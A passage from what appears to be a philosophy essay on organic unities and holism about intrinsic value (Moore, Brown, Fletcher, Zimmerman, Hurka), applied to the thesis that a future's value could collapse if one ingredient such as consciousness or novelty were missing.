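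It also matters what the mind contains besides the feeling. If it vividly perceives a lover and responds with the right emotion to admirable qualities it is aware of, it resembles Moore's deluded person and has a great good, though a lesser one than if the lover were real. If it has only the feeling of having found the perfect lover, with no idea what the lover is like, it resembles someone who feels the emotion of Beethoven's Fifth with no consciousness of the notes, and Moore would agree that almost no value is left. Yudkowsky's description fits either mind, but a realist who follows Moore can accept the harsh verdict only for the second.

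### Nothing good without pleasure

Moore (1912) comes closer to a general statement of collapse in *Intrinsic Value*, the last chapter of *Ethics*, a short book for general readers. There he argues against the hedonist view that a whole's intrinsic value is always proportional to the pleasure it contains.

This view implies that a world containing only pleasure would be better than a world that also had knowledge, love, beauty and moral qualities, if the first had even slightly more pleasure. It also implies that a drunkard who is intensely pleased at breaking crockery is in as good a state as someone who fully appreciates *King Lear*, if they have the same amount of pleasure. Moore admits that he cannot prove the view wrong, but he thinks it is self-evidently false.

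Moore suspects that people arrive at it from a more reasonable claim, that nothing is good unless it contains some pleasure. He finds this claim very plausible but is not certain whether it is true. If it is, then subtracting all the pleasure from any good whole would leave something either indifferent or bad, and pleasure is an essential ingredient of every good thing.

The route from there to hedonism is short. Call the pleasure in a good whole A, and everything else in it B.

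1. A + B is good, but B by itself has no goodness.
2. Adding something that has no goodness to A cannot produce a whole better than A by itself.
3. So A + B is never better than A by itself.
4. So the only way to make a whole better is to add pleasure to it.

Moore notes that this argument does not quite establish hedonism, since it does not strictly follow that value is proportional to the balance of pleasure over pain, though people very naturally think it does. The argument also removes his own reason for rejecting hedonism, which was that knowledge or a sense of beauty could improve a world without adding to its pleasure.

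Moore could avoid the conclusion by denying that every good thing contains pleasure, but he rejects the second step instead. He says it rests on the more general assumption that the values of A and B simply add up. Moore argues that the whole consists of A and B existing together in a particular relation, and that no law of arithmetic requires its value to equal the value A would have alone plus the value B would have alone.

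Moore replies to the hedonist with the principle of organic unities, which allows pleasure to be necessary for every good without being the only thing that makes wholes better. Suppose someone's enjoyment of *King Lear* is worth 100, and the same understanding of the play without pleasure is worth 0. The hedonist infers that the pleasure was worth at least 100, so a drunkard with equal pleasure must be in an equally good state. On Moore's principle, the pleasure alone might be worth 10, or nothing.

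The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the necessity of pleasure as Moore's settled view by this time, but he says nothing that definite in the chapter. Even if he had, the condition would require only some unspecified amount of pleasure, so a good whole that lost nine tenths of its pleasure would still meet it. Moore gives no reason to expect a steep fall in value before the pleasure runs out.

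### Feeling, consciousness and variety

Near the end of *Ethics*, Moore says it seems to him that nothing can be intrinsically good unless it contains both some feeling and some other form of consciousness, and that the feelings may always have to include some pleasure. It also seems to him that every intrinsic good is a complex whole with a considerable variety of factors, so that pleasure by itself, however intense, could never be intrinsically good. He adds that these features are not enough to make a thing good, since bad and indifferent things can have them too.

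These suggestions support Yudkowsky's verdict on the optimizer that makes discoveries nobody experiences. Its discoveries involve no feeling or consciousness, so on Moore's view they would have no intrinsic value, however many there were. Moore's view doesn't depend on what human beings happen to want, though he presents it only as how things seem to him.

Moore wrote at the end of *The Ideal* that great goods and great evils involve both awareness of an object and an emotion towards it. The one exception he allowed was the consciousness of pain, if that is a great evil. Pain can be bad without any such combination, whereas the enjoyment of a symphony can fail if any of several parts is missing.

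Moore uses "variety" to mean variety among the factors that make up a single good. His account of the chief goods does not require novelty, in the sense of one state differing from the last. Someone enjoying a symphony has a feeling, an awareness of melody and harmony, and some pleasure. If the experience repeats exactly, the second one has all the same factors, and so does the ten-millionth. The economist John Maynard Keynes, who came under Moore's influence at Cambridge, recalled Moore's chief goods as "timeless" states of contemplation and communion, largely unconnected with what came before or after.

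A melody needs different notes in succession, so someone who heard one note forever would hear no melody. A realist who wanted to condemn endless repetition could argue that a life or a history is like a melody in this respect. Moore's principle permits this argument, because a sequence of experiences can be a whole with a value of its own, but he does not make it here. When he imagines a person contemplating beautiful scenery throughout eternity, the faults he finds are that the scenery and the company do not exist and that the person believes they do.

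## Whether a part changes its value inside a whole

Moore thought that a pleasure is worth exactly as much inside a good life as it would be if nothing else existed. Many philosophers agree with him that a whole can be worth more than the sum of its parts, but think the parts themselves can become better or worse when they come together. Their position is called conditional holism, and Moore's is called Moorean holism.

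Writers use "holism" for opposite sides of this dispute. Fletcher (2010), in *Brown and Moore's Value Invariabilism vs Dancy's Variabilism*, counts both positions as kinds of holism. Thomas Hurka, in *Moore in the Middle*, calls only Moore's position holistic and calls the other the variability view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Moore's position "atomism" and its rival "holism". So when a philosopher defends holism about value, readers have to check whether that philosopher thinks parts keep their value inside a whole.

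The dispute matters to the fragility thesis because it concerns what remains when one ingredient disappears. Suppose a future still contains pleasure but has lost whatever made the pleasure worth having. According to Moorean holism, the pleasure has the same value as before, and the lost value belonged to the combination. According to conditional holism, the pleasure itself may have become worthless.

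### Happiness on a condition

One influential case for conditional holism comes from Immanuel Kant, as Christine Korsgaard interprets him. *Two distinctions in goodness* (Korsgaard 1983) separates two contrasts that people often confuse. One is between things we value for their own sake and things we value as means. The other is between things that have their value in themselves and things that get it from another source. So a thing can be good for its own sake even though its goodness depends on something else. Korsgaard calls such a good extrinsic, but it has intrinsic value in the sense used here.

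Happiness is the main example. We want it for its own sake, but Kant thought it was good only when a good will accompanied it. He held that a good will is good unconditionally and shines "like a jewel" even if it achieves nothing.

Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, describes three ways the value of happiness might depend on a good will. Happiness might help a good person do their duty, be something a good person deserves, or become valuable because a good person chooses it. Langton thinks desert matters most to Kant, who wrote that an impartial spectator could take no delight in the unbroken prosperity of someone without a trace of good will. Korsgaard emphasizes choice instead.

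A realist can accept Kant's condition without accepting Korsgaard's account of it, on which choosing happiness makes it good and its value therefore depends on an attitude. The realist can say instead that happiness is good because the person deserves it, whether or not anyone approves of it. Langton argues more generally that a thing's value can depend on its relations to other things and still be objective, and notes that Moore allowed this.

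Suppose a good will is worth 50 by itself, and happiness adds another 50 only when a good will accompanies it. Removing the happiness leaves a value of 50, but removing the good will leaves happiness that is worth nothing. The good will is therefore an essential ingredient, while happiness is not. Kant calls the good will the condition of every other good, so for him a world of healthy, talented and happy people would be worth nothing if none of them had a good will, which is a more sweeping loss of value than any Moore described.

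Korsgaard (1986), in *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, explains why something might have this role. If an end is good only on some condition, we can ask what justifies it, and then what justifies that. We can stop asking only when we reach something unconditionally good, which is the source of the other things' value. She thinks Aristotle gave this role to contemplation, the activity of understanding the order of the world. Contemplation makes it worth being born, whereas amusement is worth having only because we are alive anyway and need to rest.

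Kant explicitly denied that contemplation could be the source of value, and Korsgaard thinks Aristotle's argument implies that moral virtue could not be the source either. So philosophers who agree that all other goods depend on one ingredient can still disagree about which one it is. The argument also leaves open whether there is only one, since the questions could end at several unconditional goods.

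### Values and reasons

Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, defends conditional holism by appealing to an essential link between values and reasons, so the view does not need a single source of value. If something is valuable, we have reason to protect it or care about it, and it would be odd to have strong reason to protect something with no value.

Moore's principle seems to allow that a very good life may need something, such as novelty, that has no value of its own. A conditional holist can say that novelty is itself valuable in that life, and that this value gives us a reason to keep it.

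A Moorean can reply that the reason to preserve the part comes from the value of the whole, since Moore distinguishes being valuable from being part of something valuable. To defeat this reply, Dancy has to show that a reason to preserve something must come from that thing's own value.

### Two conditions that cannot both hold

Brown (2007), in *Two Kinds of Holism about Values*, sets out the dispute in a simple formal model. Let V(x) be the value that x has considered alone, and let V(x in w) be the value x has as a part of the whole w. Suppose w consists of x and y, which do not overlap. The model has two conditions:

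- Invariabilism: V(x in w) = V(x), and the same holds for every part in every whole.
- Additivism: V(w) = V(x in w) + V(y in w).

Together these imply that V(w) = V(x) + V(y), which Brown calls atomism. On this view, we could find the value of any whole by valuing its parts separately and adding the results. Brown thinks atomism is absurd. It implies, for example, that if pleasure is good by itself, a torturer's pleasure in a victim's pain improves the situation as much as an equal pleasure in anything else.

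So we must reject at least one condition, unless we deny that there are any organic unities. Moore rejects additivism and keeps invariabilism, while Dancy rejects invariabilism. Fletcher points out that Dancy also rejects additivism, because Dancy thinks a part can contribute less value to a whole than it has in that whole. But rejecting invariabilism is enough to avoid atomism.

Brown prefers Moore's choice for two reasons. He thinks conditional holism assigns more values than we can use. We need to know what a thing is worth considered as a whole. Once we know this for the pleasure, the pain and the combination of the two, a further value for the pleasure inside the combination is redundant. He also argues that constant values preserve a necessary connection between values and reasons, which Dancy himself accepts.

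Dancy and Brown therefore both appeal to the link between values and reasons. That link cannot settle their dispute until we know which reasons a thing's value is supposed to give us, and whether they are reasons to care about that thing alone or about the states that contain it.

### Pleasure at being admired

Fletcher answers Brown's point about redundant values with the example of a man who takes pleasure in believing that a woman admires him. Most of us think his pleasure is better if she does admire him than if she is indifferent to him or loathes him, even if it feels exactly the same.

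Fletcher's Moorean gives the pleasure a value of 5 in all three cases. Her admiration is worth 5, her indifference 0 and her loathing −5. Fletcher supposes that the three wholes are worth 20, 3 and −10. Subtracting the values of the parts from each total gives the value of the combination. The last column shows the value a conditional holist would give the pleasure if they accepted the same totals and the same values for her attitude, and treated each total as the sum of its parts.

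| Her real attitude | Pleasure (Moorean) | Her attitude | Combination (Moorean) | Total | Pleasure (conditional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admiration | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Indifference | 5 | 0 | −2 | 3 | 3 |
| Loathing | 5 | −5 | −10 | −10 | −5 |

Fletcher himself suggests simpler figures for the conditional view: 5 for the pleasure when she admires the man and −5 when she loathes him. He gives no figure for indifference. He wants to show that the pleasure's value can change, not to match the totals.

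If her admiration gives way to indifference, the total falls from 20 to 3 on either view. The admiration accounted for 5 of the 17 units lost. The Moorean attributes the other 12 to a fall in the value of the combination from 10 to −2, while the conditional holist attributes them to a fall in the value of the pleasure from 15 to 3.

Fletcher thinks this example presents Brown with a dilemma. If the Moorean gives the man's pleasure the same value in every case, the theory contradicts our judgement that the pleasure is better when she admires him. The Moorean can avoid this by saying that we were judging different things: pleasure together with admiration, with indifference, and with loathing. But then Moore's view is no simpler than conditional holism, because it needs a new object for every new value that conditional holism assigns.

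Fletcher also suspects that changing the object of a judgement distorts it. If we learn that a man who went to prison was innocent, we seem to change our minds about the punishment itself, rather than start thinking about a larger whole that includes the punishment and his innocence. He concludes that the two views are at worst equally complicated, and that conditional holism may be better because it leaves our judgements as they are.

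Brown could answer that the larger wholes are not an extra commitment of Moore's view. A conditional holist also believes that pleasure together with loathing is a state of affairs and must be able to say how good it is. So both theories need values for the wholes, but only conditional holism also needs the values of the parts to change. Fletcher's point about distortion does not depend on how many values each theory needs, and it seems the stronger of the two points.

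### Which part changes

The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the woman's attitude keeps its value and the man's pleasure does not. But we could just as well keep the value of the pleasure at 5 and let the value of her attitude vary. Her admiration would then be worth 15 when he enjoys it, her indifference −2 and her loathing −15. The totals would still be 20, 3 and −10. We could also divide the change between the two parts in infinitely many ways.

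Noah Lemos thinks conditional holists face a serious problem, because they explain the value of a whole by saying that its parts have changed in value, but have no principled way of saying which part changed or by how much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brown similarly asks why we should say that pleasure in someone else's pain becomes bad, rather than that the pain becomes worse because somebody enjoys it. Moore doesn't have to choose, because he assigns the extra badness to the combination.

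Hurka suggests that when someone admires a beautiful object, the beauty itself becomes more valuable, because admiring something with no intrinsic value would involve a kind of mistake. Lemos objects that we can admire a skilful tennis shot or a well-cut suit without thinking that either is good in itself.

A conditional holist might reply that Moore faces the same difficulty, because he also holds that a part can contribute different amounts to different wholes. Lemos answers that a Moorean does not explain the value of the whole by adding up these contributions, so it does not matter if there is no fact about how large each one is.

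The objection is weaker where we already have a firm view about what has improved. In *Moore in the Middle*, Hurka discusses a case from Derek Parfit in which someone works to save Venice and dies, and Venice later survives because of those efforts. It is much more natural to say that the person's life and work turned out better than to say that their life is worth what it always was and the extra value belongs to a whole made up of the work, Venice's later survival and the causal link between them.

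In other cases Moore's view fits better. Some people think it is good when a wicked person suffers. If the suffering had changed from bad to good, the right response would be plain pleasure. Hurka thinks the right response is sombre, with some satisfaction that justice is being done and some regret at the pain, which makes sense only if the pain is still bad. In *value theory*, he makes a related point about equality. Neither person's happiness becomes better because the other is equally happy, so any value in the equality must belong to the relation between them.

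### Enjoyment and worthwhile activity

In Appendix I of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit makes another suggestion that is closer to the fragility thesis. Hedonists say that only pleasure is good for us. Others say that knowledge, love, rational activity and the awareness of beauty are good for us whether or not we enjoy them. Parfit suggests that each side may be half right. What is good may be to have these things while strongly wanting them, and either part may have little or no value without the other.

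In *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*, Hurka (2019) distinguishes radical from moderate forms of this idea. In a radical form, each half is worth nothing alone. If a worthwhile activity and a person's enjoyment of it are worth 100 units together and 0 apart, removing the enjoyment destroys all 100. A Moorean will say that the activity is still worth 0, as it always was, and that all 100 units belonged to the combination. A conditional holist might say that the activity and the enjoyment were worth 50 each, and that removing the enjoyment eliminates its 50 and lowers the activity's value from 50 to 0. Removing the activity and keeping the enjoyment also destroys all 100 units on either view.

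In a moderate form, each half has some value of its own. If the activity is worth 60 without the enjoyment, losing the enjoyment is a graded loss of 40, and again the loss is the same whichever form of holism we accept. Parfit's phrase "little or no value" covers both the radical form and moderate forms in which very little value remains.

Parfit discusses what is good for a person, but someone could propose the same structure for the value of the world, and Hurka's objections would apply there too.

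One of these objections is that the combined good requires pleasure in the valuable activity itself. Someone who reads poetry without enjoying it, while enjoying a piece of chocolate, does not have that good. Hurka concludes that hedonists had not found even half of the truth, because they valued pleasure as such. A civilization could therefore do excellent science and feel intense pleasure all the time, and still lack Parfit's combined good because none of the pleasure was in the science.

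Hurka also doubts that so little value remains when one half is missing. He imagines that Picasso painted only for money and would happily have counted blades of grass if it had paid better. This Picasso has many other pleasures, including love, but takes none in painting itself. On the radical form of Parfit's suggestion, his life is no better than if he had earned the same money by counting grass. Hurka thinks it is considerably better. People who disagree may be imagining a life with no joy at all and responding to that general lack of pleasure.

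Hurka makes the corresponding argument about enjoyment. Aristotle presumably took pleasure in what he believed was his knowledge of the laws of motion, although much of his physics was false. Hurka thinks this pleasure had significant value because it was a fitting response to what Aristotle believed he had. He compares it to the pleasure of someone who mistakenly believes a friend has succeeded. That pleasure is still benevolent and still seems good.

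If these judgements are correct, the loss of either half is graded. A realist who expects a collapse must dispute Hurka's verdicts on Picasso and Aristotle, and switching from Moorean to conditional holism would not help. But the examples do not show that discoveries would be worth anything in a universe without consciousness, because Picasso and Aristotle are both conscious and each lacks only one relation between his feelings and his work.

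### The same totals by different routes

Hurka argues in *Moore in the Middle* that Mooreans and conditional holists can always assign the same value to a whole. If two things are worth 5 each apart and 15 together, a Moorean adds 5 for the combination, and a conditional holist raises the value of one part from 5 to 10.

The method works for any whole. To turn a Moorean account into a conditional one, we add the value of the combination to one of the parts or divide it among several. To go the other way, we return each part to the value it has alone and assign the difference to the combination. We can do the same for what remains after a part has gone. The loss is the total value of the original whole minus the total value of what remains, so it is the same on both accounts.

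Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, gives another reason not to worry too much about the value of the parts. He argues that whether value is additive matters only when, roughly, the parts and the wholes can all exist independently. Novelty cannot exist without something that is novel, so it does not meet this condition. But a future with novelty and a future without it are both possible, and we can ask how much better the first would be without deciding what novelty itself is worth in it.

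The choice between the views still affects how we describe a bad future. Hurka considers the idea that no number of whooping cranes could make up for the complete absence of humanity and its achievements. A conditional holist can say that each additional crane is worth less than the one before. A Moorean has to say that every crane is worth the same, but the group as a whole has a negative value that grows just fast enough to keep the total below a limit. Hurka finds this "hopelessly artificial".

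We can describe Yudkowsky's endlessly repeated experience in the same two ways. Suppose the first occurrence is worth 10 and each repetition adds half as much as the one before. Ten occurrences are then worth just under 20, and the total never reaches 20 however many more follow. The conditional holist says the later experiences are worth almost nothing. The Moorean says all ten are worth 10 each, for a sum of 100, and the repetition has a value of about −80. Neither form of holism implies that the added value should halve each time. That is a separate judgement about repetition, and a philosopher who thinks every repetition adds another 10 can accept either form.

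The two forms of holism can agree about how much value a future loses, even though they disagree about where that value was. They therefore answer one natural objection to the fragility thesis differently. The objection is that an eternity of one perfect experience can't be nearly worthless, because each moment would be as good as the first. A conditional holist who accepts the thesis has to deny that the later moments are as good, while a Moorean can accept that they are and still think the future as a whole is worth very little.

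## Whether organic unities can be explained away

Mooreans and conditional holists both deny that we can find the value of a whole by valuing its parts separately and adding the results. Zimmerman doubts this, because he thinks some of the usual examples only look like organic unities when philosophers assign values to things that have none, and that simple addition may work once they stop. If he is right, realists who base the fragility of value on organic unities may be relying on something that does not exist.

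### Malicious pleasure

Zimmerman looks most closely at the example of John's being pleased at Mary's pain. Most people think this state is bad, although pleasure in general seems good. The obvious explanation is that Mary's pain is a greater evil than John's pleasure is a good. But the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm and Noah Lemos point out that John may be wrong about Mary. If she is in no pain, her pain can't outweigh his pleasure, and his state still seems bad. In *The Ideal*, Moore likewise found cruelty equally odious whether the pain was real or imaginary. He also thought that cruelty gets worse the more the cruel person enjoys it. If the enjoyment were a good that a greater evil outweighed, more of it should make the state less bad.

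Not everyone accepts that malicious pleasure is bad in itself. *Pleasure and intrinsic goodness* (Conee, 1980) defends hedonism against C. D. Broad's objection that the pleasure of malice is not intrinsically good. Anyone who agrees with the hedonist has no organic unity to explain here. Zimmerman assumes for the sake of discussion that malicious pleasure is bad.

Chisholm says that the whole defeats the goodness of the pleasure, and he distinguishes defeat from outweighing. Outweighing works by ordinary addition. If someone enjoys a concert despite a headache, and the enjoyment is worth 10 and the headache −3, the evening is worth 7.

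Lemos (1994), in *Chisholm's definition of organic unity*, sets out two conditions for a whole to defeat some of the goodness of a part. The part must be good and better than the whole, and any bad part that is worse than the whole must belong to the good part. The concert fails the second condition because the headache is worse than the evening and is not part of the enjoyment. John's malice meets both conditions. Zimmerman assigns −10 to the malice and +5 to John's simply being pleased, and the malice has no part worse than −10. Lemos thinks it a merit of the definition that it does not mention a sum of values.

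Zimmerman distinguishes three degrees of defeat. If a pleasure worth 5 is part of a whole worth 3, the whole has mitigated the pleasure's goodness. A whole worth 0 has nullified that goodness, and a whole worth −10 has inverted it. Mitigation resembles a graded loss, unless it leaves hardly any value, and nullification resembles a collapse. Inversion is worse than a collapse, since it would be better if the whole did not exist.

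Defeat describes only some of the cases that matter to the fragility thesis. If a Moorean thinks that each replay of a perfect experience is good but that the endless series is worth almost nothing, she believes that the series defeats nearly all the goodness of its moments. But when a man looks at a fine picture and feels nothing, on Moore's view there is little for the whole to defeat, because his awareness of the picture has little value by itself. He lacks the extra value that awareness and emotion have together, which Chisholm would call enhancement.

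### Looking for a hidden part

By Moore's formula, John's malice has a value as a whole of −15. Zimmerman remarks that once we have isolated this −15, we may suspect that it belongs to some part we have overlooked. He suggests that Mary's pain might count as a part, even if it is imaginary, because it is what John's pleasure is about. Other candidates are John's experiencing an inappropriate emotion and the relation between the pleasure and its object.

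The philosopher W. D. Ross had already rejected the last suggestion. He argued that when elements owe some of their value to being present together, their being together is not a further element. Zimmerman thinks this is reasonable for objects but less clear for states, since a particular instance of a relation might be part of a state.

Zimmerman does not insist that any of these candidates succeeds. They all rely on a method that works too easily, since for any whole we can posit an extra part and assign it whatever value is left over. Anyone who appeals to a hidden part therefore needs a separate reason to think that it exists and has that value. Zimmerman also notes that a conditional holist can avoid the organic unity by saying that the pleasure has turned bad. His own solution keeps the parts and their values fixed.

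### States too thin to have a value

Zimmerman (1983) first proposed that solution in *Evaluatively Incomplete States of Affairs*. He illustrates it with a simple form of hedonism, on which the value of a pleasure is its intensity multiplied by its duration. If Smith's pleasure has intensity 10 and duration 5, it is worth 50, and if Jones's has intensity 20 and duration 2, it is worth 40. Without the durations, the theory does not determine which is better, Smith's being pleased to intensity 10 or Jones's being pleased to intensity 20, because neither description contains enough information to fix a value.

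Zimmerman later called such states evaluatively inadequate. They are not good, bad, or neutral. They have no value, which is different from having a value of zero, just as the number 2 has no temperature and so is not colder than a stove. An inadequate state can still derive a value from the fuller state that makes it true. Smith's being pleased to intensity 10 has a derivative value of 50 when his pleasure has duration 5, and 200 when it has duration 20.

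Zimmerman treats John's being pleased in the same way, except that here the description leaves out the object of the pleasure. "John is pleased" is true both when he is glad of a friend's success and when he is gloating over Mary. Zimmerman thinks the bare state of being pleased has no value of its own, so when John gloats there is no goodness for the whole to defeat. The −10 belongs to his being pleased at Mary's pain.

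If that is so, we need to know why pleasure seems good when we consider it by itself. Zimmerman suspects that people confuse John's being pleased with his being *just* pleased, meaning pleased in a way that is neither appropriate nor inappropriate, and neither deserved nor undeserved. Being just pleased may well be good. But John's malicious pleasure is inappropriate, so his malice does not contain the state of being just pleased, and the goodness of that state is no evidence that anything in the malice is good.

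Zimmerman's positive argument relies on a link between value and attitudes that Chisholm and Lemos also accept. If something is good, it is fitting for anyone who considers it to favour it for its own sake. So if John's being pleased remained good inside his malice, it would be fitting to favour part of the malice. Zimmerman finds nothing in the malice to favour. Critics of organic unities speak of "evaluative schizophrenia" when someone condemns a whole and applauds a part of it. Lemos answers that charge in *Organic Unities, Summation, and the Problem of Evil*, and Zimmerman responds to him in *Organic Unities and the Problem of Evil* (2019).

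Some reasons to believe in valueless states have nothing to do with malice. One example is the state that either there are rocks or Smith is enormously pleased, where the pleasure would be worth 1,000,000. The existence of rocks is enough to make this true, so it would be absurd to assign the state a value of 500,000. Chisholm called such states neutral. If they were, it should not matter whether we bring about this one or the state that either there are rocks or Smith is very slightly pleased, but Zimmerman thinks it is plainly more reasonable to choose the first. He concludes that neither has any intrinsic value, not even neutral value, although the first has a better chance of coming about through something very good.

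Assigning +5 to John's bare pleasure overstates the difference between Moore and Zimmerman. Moore doubted whether an emotion isolated from its object has any value, and was certain that it does not have much. If he gave the pleasure a value of 0, the whole would have no good to defeat, but it would still be an organic unity, since a part worth 0 would belong to a whole worth −10. Zimmerman says the pleasure has no value at all, not even 0, so there is no value to add up. Moore and Zimmerman would then agree that the malice is worth −10 and that nothing in it is good, but disagree about whether it is an organic unity.

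### Preferring pleasure to pain

Lemos objects to the idea that bare pleasure has no value. If John's being pleased is evaluatively inadequate, then presumably Jane's being in pain is too, and neither can be intrinsically better than the other. But surely we should prefer John's being pleased to Jane's being in pain. If that preference is fitting, the two states must have values.

Zimmerman replies that we should prefer John's being pleased, but not for its own sake. Whenever John is pleased, some fuller state has a value, and we prefer his being pleased because of that fuller state. In the same way, someone offered two sealed envelopes might prefer the one from the richer donor without thinking the envelope itself is worth anything.

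The reply works well if simple hedonism is true, as Zimmerman assumes, because every fuller state of pleasure is then good and every fuller state of pain is bad. It is weaker if some pleasure is malicious and bad and some distress is compassionate and good. In 1983 Zimmerman suggested that pleasure might still be the better bet if bad pleasures and good displeasures are rare, although he doubted that it was. On that account, our preference for pleasure depends on how common malice is, and we might have to reverse it in a world full of sadists. Someone who would still prefer a stranger's pleasure to a stranger's pain in that world has the kind of preference Lemos is talking about. It is hard to be sure that anyone has it, because when we try to imagine someone simply being pleased, we tend to imagine them being pleased about something harmless.

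### Compassion

Zimmerman has more difficulty with compassion. Suppose Jane is pained by Mary's pain. Many philosophers think her compassion is good, but it hurts, and the hurt seems bad. Mixed feelings appear to be the right response here, whereas Zimmerman thought them absurd in the case of malice.

He once treated compassion like malicious pleasure, as a whole none of whose parts has value, but later decided this was a mistake. He now grants for the sake of argument that Jane's being in pain, to a definite intensity and for a definite time, is bad, and that her being pained at Mary's pain is good. (He does not believe that compassion is good.) A good whole then has a bad part, and he cannot say that the part is too unspecific to have a value.

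Instead, he proposes that another part, Jane's experiencing an appropriate emotion, balances it. If her pain is worth −50 and her compassion is worth +10, the appropriateness has to be worth +60. Zimmerman admits he has no argument that the values balance this way, and says only that he knows of no good reason to deny it.

Zimmerman did not insist on this kind of hidden part in John's case, and the same suspicion applies to it here. It also seems too unspecific by his own standards, since "Jane is experiencing an appropriate emotion" leaves out which emotion it is, how strong it is and what it is about. We might well refuse to give it a value until we knew. The case for organic unities is therefore stronger in compassion than in malice. This is compatible with Zimmerman's conclusion, which is only that the examples leave the matter open and that Moore was much too confident when he called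 the existence of organic unities certain.

### Counting each value once

Philosophers who think the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts still have to decide which parts to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a whole made up of three independent goods worth 10, 20 and 30. We would expect the whole to be worth 60. But each pair of goods is also a part of the whole, and the pairs are worth 30, 40 and 50. If we count the pairs as well as the single goods, the total is 180.

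Gilbert Harman pointed out this problem in 1967 and suggested that only some states have *basic* intrinsic value. Perrine, in *Basic Final Value and Zimmerman's The Nature of Intrinsic Value*, explains that a state has basic value when it is valuable and the value of other states does not explain why. The three separate goods have basic value and the pairs do not, so we count only 10, 20 and 30. Perrine notes that Moore can accept this distinction too. Someone who thinks the total is more than the sum of the parts still has to know which parts to add.

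*Basic Intrinsic Value* (Feldman 2000) uses the concept of basic intrinsic value to defend the view that values add up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Feldman holds that a state with basic intrinsic value must have a definite amount of it, that no organic unity can defeat this value, and that the value of an entire world is the sum of the basic values in it. A natural way to meet these conditions is to give basic value only to states described so fully that no further detail could change their value. "John is pleased" would not qualify, but "John is pleased, this much and for this long, at Mary's pain" might.

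On Zimmerman's more exact definition, a state has basic value when it has value and none of its proper parts does. Suppose John is pleased at Mary's pain while sitting down and smoking a cigar. This state is worth −10, but so are two of its parts, his being pleased at her pain while sitting and his being pleased at her pain. Adding the values of these two parts would give −20. Only his pleasure at her pain has basic value, so we count its −10 once and ignore the sitting and the smoking.

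Perrine argues that Zimmerman's definition is inconsistent with a plausible assumption about value, and proposes a different account. *What Is Basic Intrinsic Value?* (2021) raises another problem. Knowing something includes believing it truly. If both knowledge and true belief are good, then knowledge has a valuable part, so on Zimmerman's definition it cannot have basic value, even if knowing is better than merely believing truly.

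Lemos adds that some states may have no exact value to add. The badness of John's pleasure may depend on how much pain he thinks Mary is in, and he may have no precise amount in mind. Zimmerman suggests adding ranges instead. A state worth between −12 and −8 and another worth between 3 and 5 would together be worth between −9 and −3. If that fails, Zimmerman would give up strict addition and claim only that the value of a whole stays in proportion to the basic values of its parts.

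### Collapse without organic unities

Suppose these problems have solutions, and the value of a world is the sum of the values of its complete states. In the earlier example of enjoying a beautiful object, an additive theorist can then say that the complete state of awareness, emotion and true belief is worth 100, and that none of these elements has value when we describe it without the others.

If the viewer stops feeling anything, a different complete state replaces the one worth 100. In the new state, someone sees the beautiful qualities and is unmoved, which is worth about 1 if Moore was right about such viewers. This accounts for the loss of 99 without assuming that the value of any whole differs from the sum of the values of its parts. A value can therefore collapse even if there are no organic unities, because removing one element removes the thing that had the value.

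Addition is also compatible with a graded loss. If the viewer keeps the awareness and the emotion but the beautiful object is imaginary, the new complete state might be worth 40. Adding up complete states doesn't determine whether the right figure is 40 or 1, so we have to judge the value of the new state, as Moore did.

Zimmerman's objection does not apply to these judgements. He finds it odd to say that parts *do* keep their separate values inside a whole whose value fails to reflect them. He does not object to the weaker claim, made by Broad and Hurka, that the value of a whole may differ from the values its parts *would* have if they existed separately. The fragility thesis requires only this weaker claim, since the thesis concerns what would be left if an ingredient disappeared.

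The objection does undermine one argument for the thesis. Someone can accept Yudkowsky's claim that discoveries and the feeling of discovery are each worth almost nothing without the other, and still believe that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. A good future that has both seems to be an organic unity, because each part seems almost worthless alone. But such a future does not contain feelings *without* discoveries, any more than John's malice contains his being just pleased. It contains feelings of discovery, and that description may be too incomplete to have a value until we say whether there are any discoveries.

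A realist who wants to defend a collapse in value therefore has to defend the verdicts themselves. Showing that value is not additive would not establish them, because an organic whole can lose its value by degrees. It is also unnecessary, because complete states can collapse in value even if value is additive.

Adding up values makes more of a difference when what is missing is a relation between states. Suppose a perfect experience is a complete state worth 10, and that nothing can defeat its value. Then a million repetitions are worth ten million, and Yudkowsky's future without boredom loses nothing by being repetitive. Heathwood describes a similar dispute about single lives. Some philosophers think a life of varied days is better than one that repeats the same day, even if the days are equally good. Critics answer that variety is useful because its absence causes boredom, and that we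 may prefer it only for this reason. That answer does not fit Yudkowsky's imagined mind, which never gets bored.

An additive theorist who still thinks the repetition is nearly worthless has to assign basic value to larger states. A complete state might have to specify whether the same experience has happened before, or the entire sequence might be the smallest thing with a value. Zimmerman's method permits either. In 1983 he listed details that someone might want to know before putting a value on Smith's pleasure at Jones's pain, including how long it lasts, what sort of people they are and whether Jones deserves to suffer. He accepts that his account is compatible with theories on which only an entire world has a value, although he suspects that the truth is less extreme. On such a theory the value of the world is a sum with one term, so the principle of addition doesn't limit how much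 of that value could be lost if a single ingredient were missing.

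## When losing one ingredient destroys most of the value

Someone who says that a good would collapse without some ingredient is comparing two complete states, one with the ingredient and one without it. Let V(w) be the value of a whole w. Let V(w without p) be the value of what would exist instead if the ingredient p were missing and everything else stayed as much the same as it could. If V(w) is positive, the loss of p is a collapse when this ratio is close to zero:

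V(w without p) ÷ V(w)

The threshold for calling a loss a collapse is partly a matter of choice. In *Better Futures*, William MacAskill (2025) asks whether futures mostly fall into two groups, those with more than 90 percent of the value humanity could feasibly achieve and those with less than 1 percent. One percent is a convenient threshold here too, while a loss that leaves 20 or 40 percent of the value is clearly graded.

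Mooreans, conditional holists and people who think value is additive can all use this ratio, because it does not depend on what any part is worth by itself.

### Holism and collapse are independent

An organic whole can lose very little value when it loses a part. Erik Carlson (2016), in *Organiska helheter och kontextualism om finalt värde*, illustrates organic wholes with breakfast cutlery. A spoon is more useful than a knife for eating breakfast, but a spoon and a knife are probably better than two spoons. Someone who loses the knife can still eat with the spoon.

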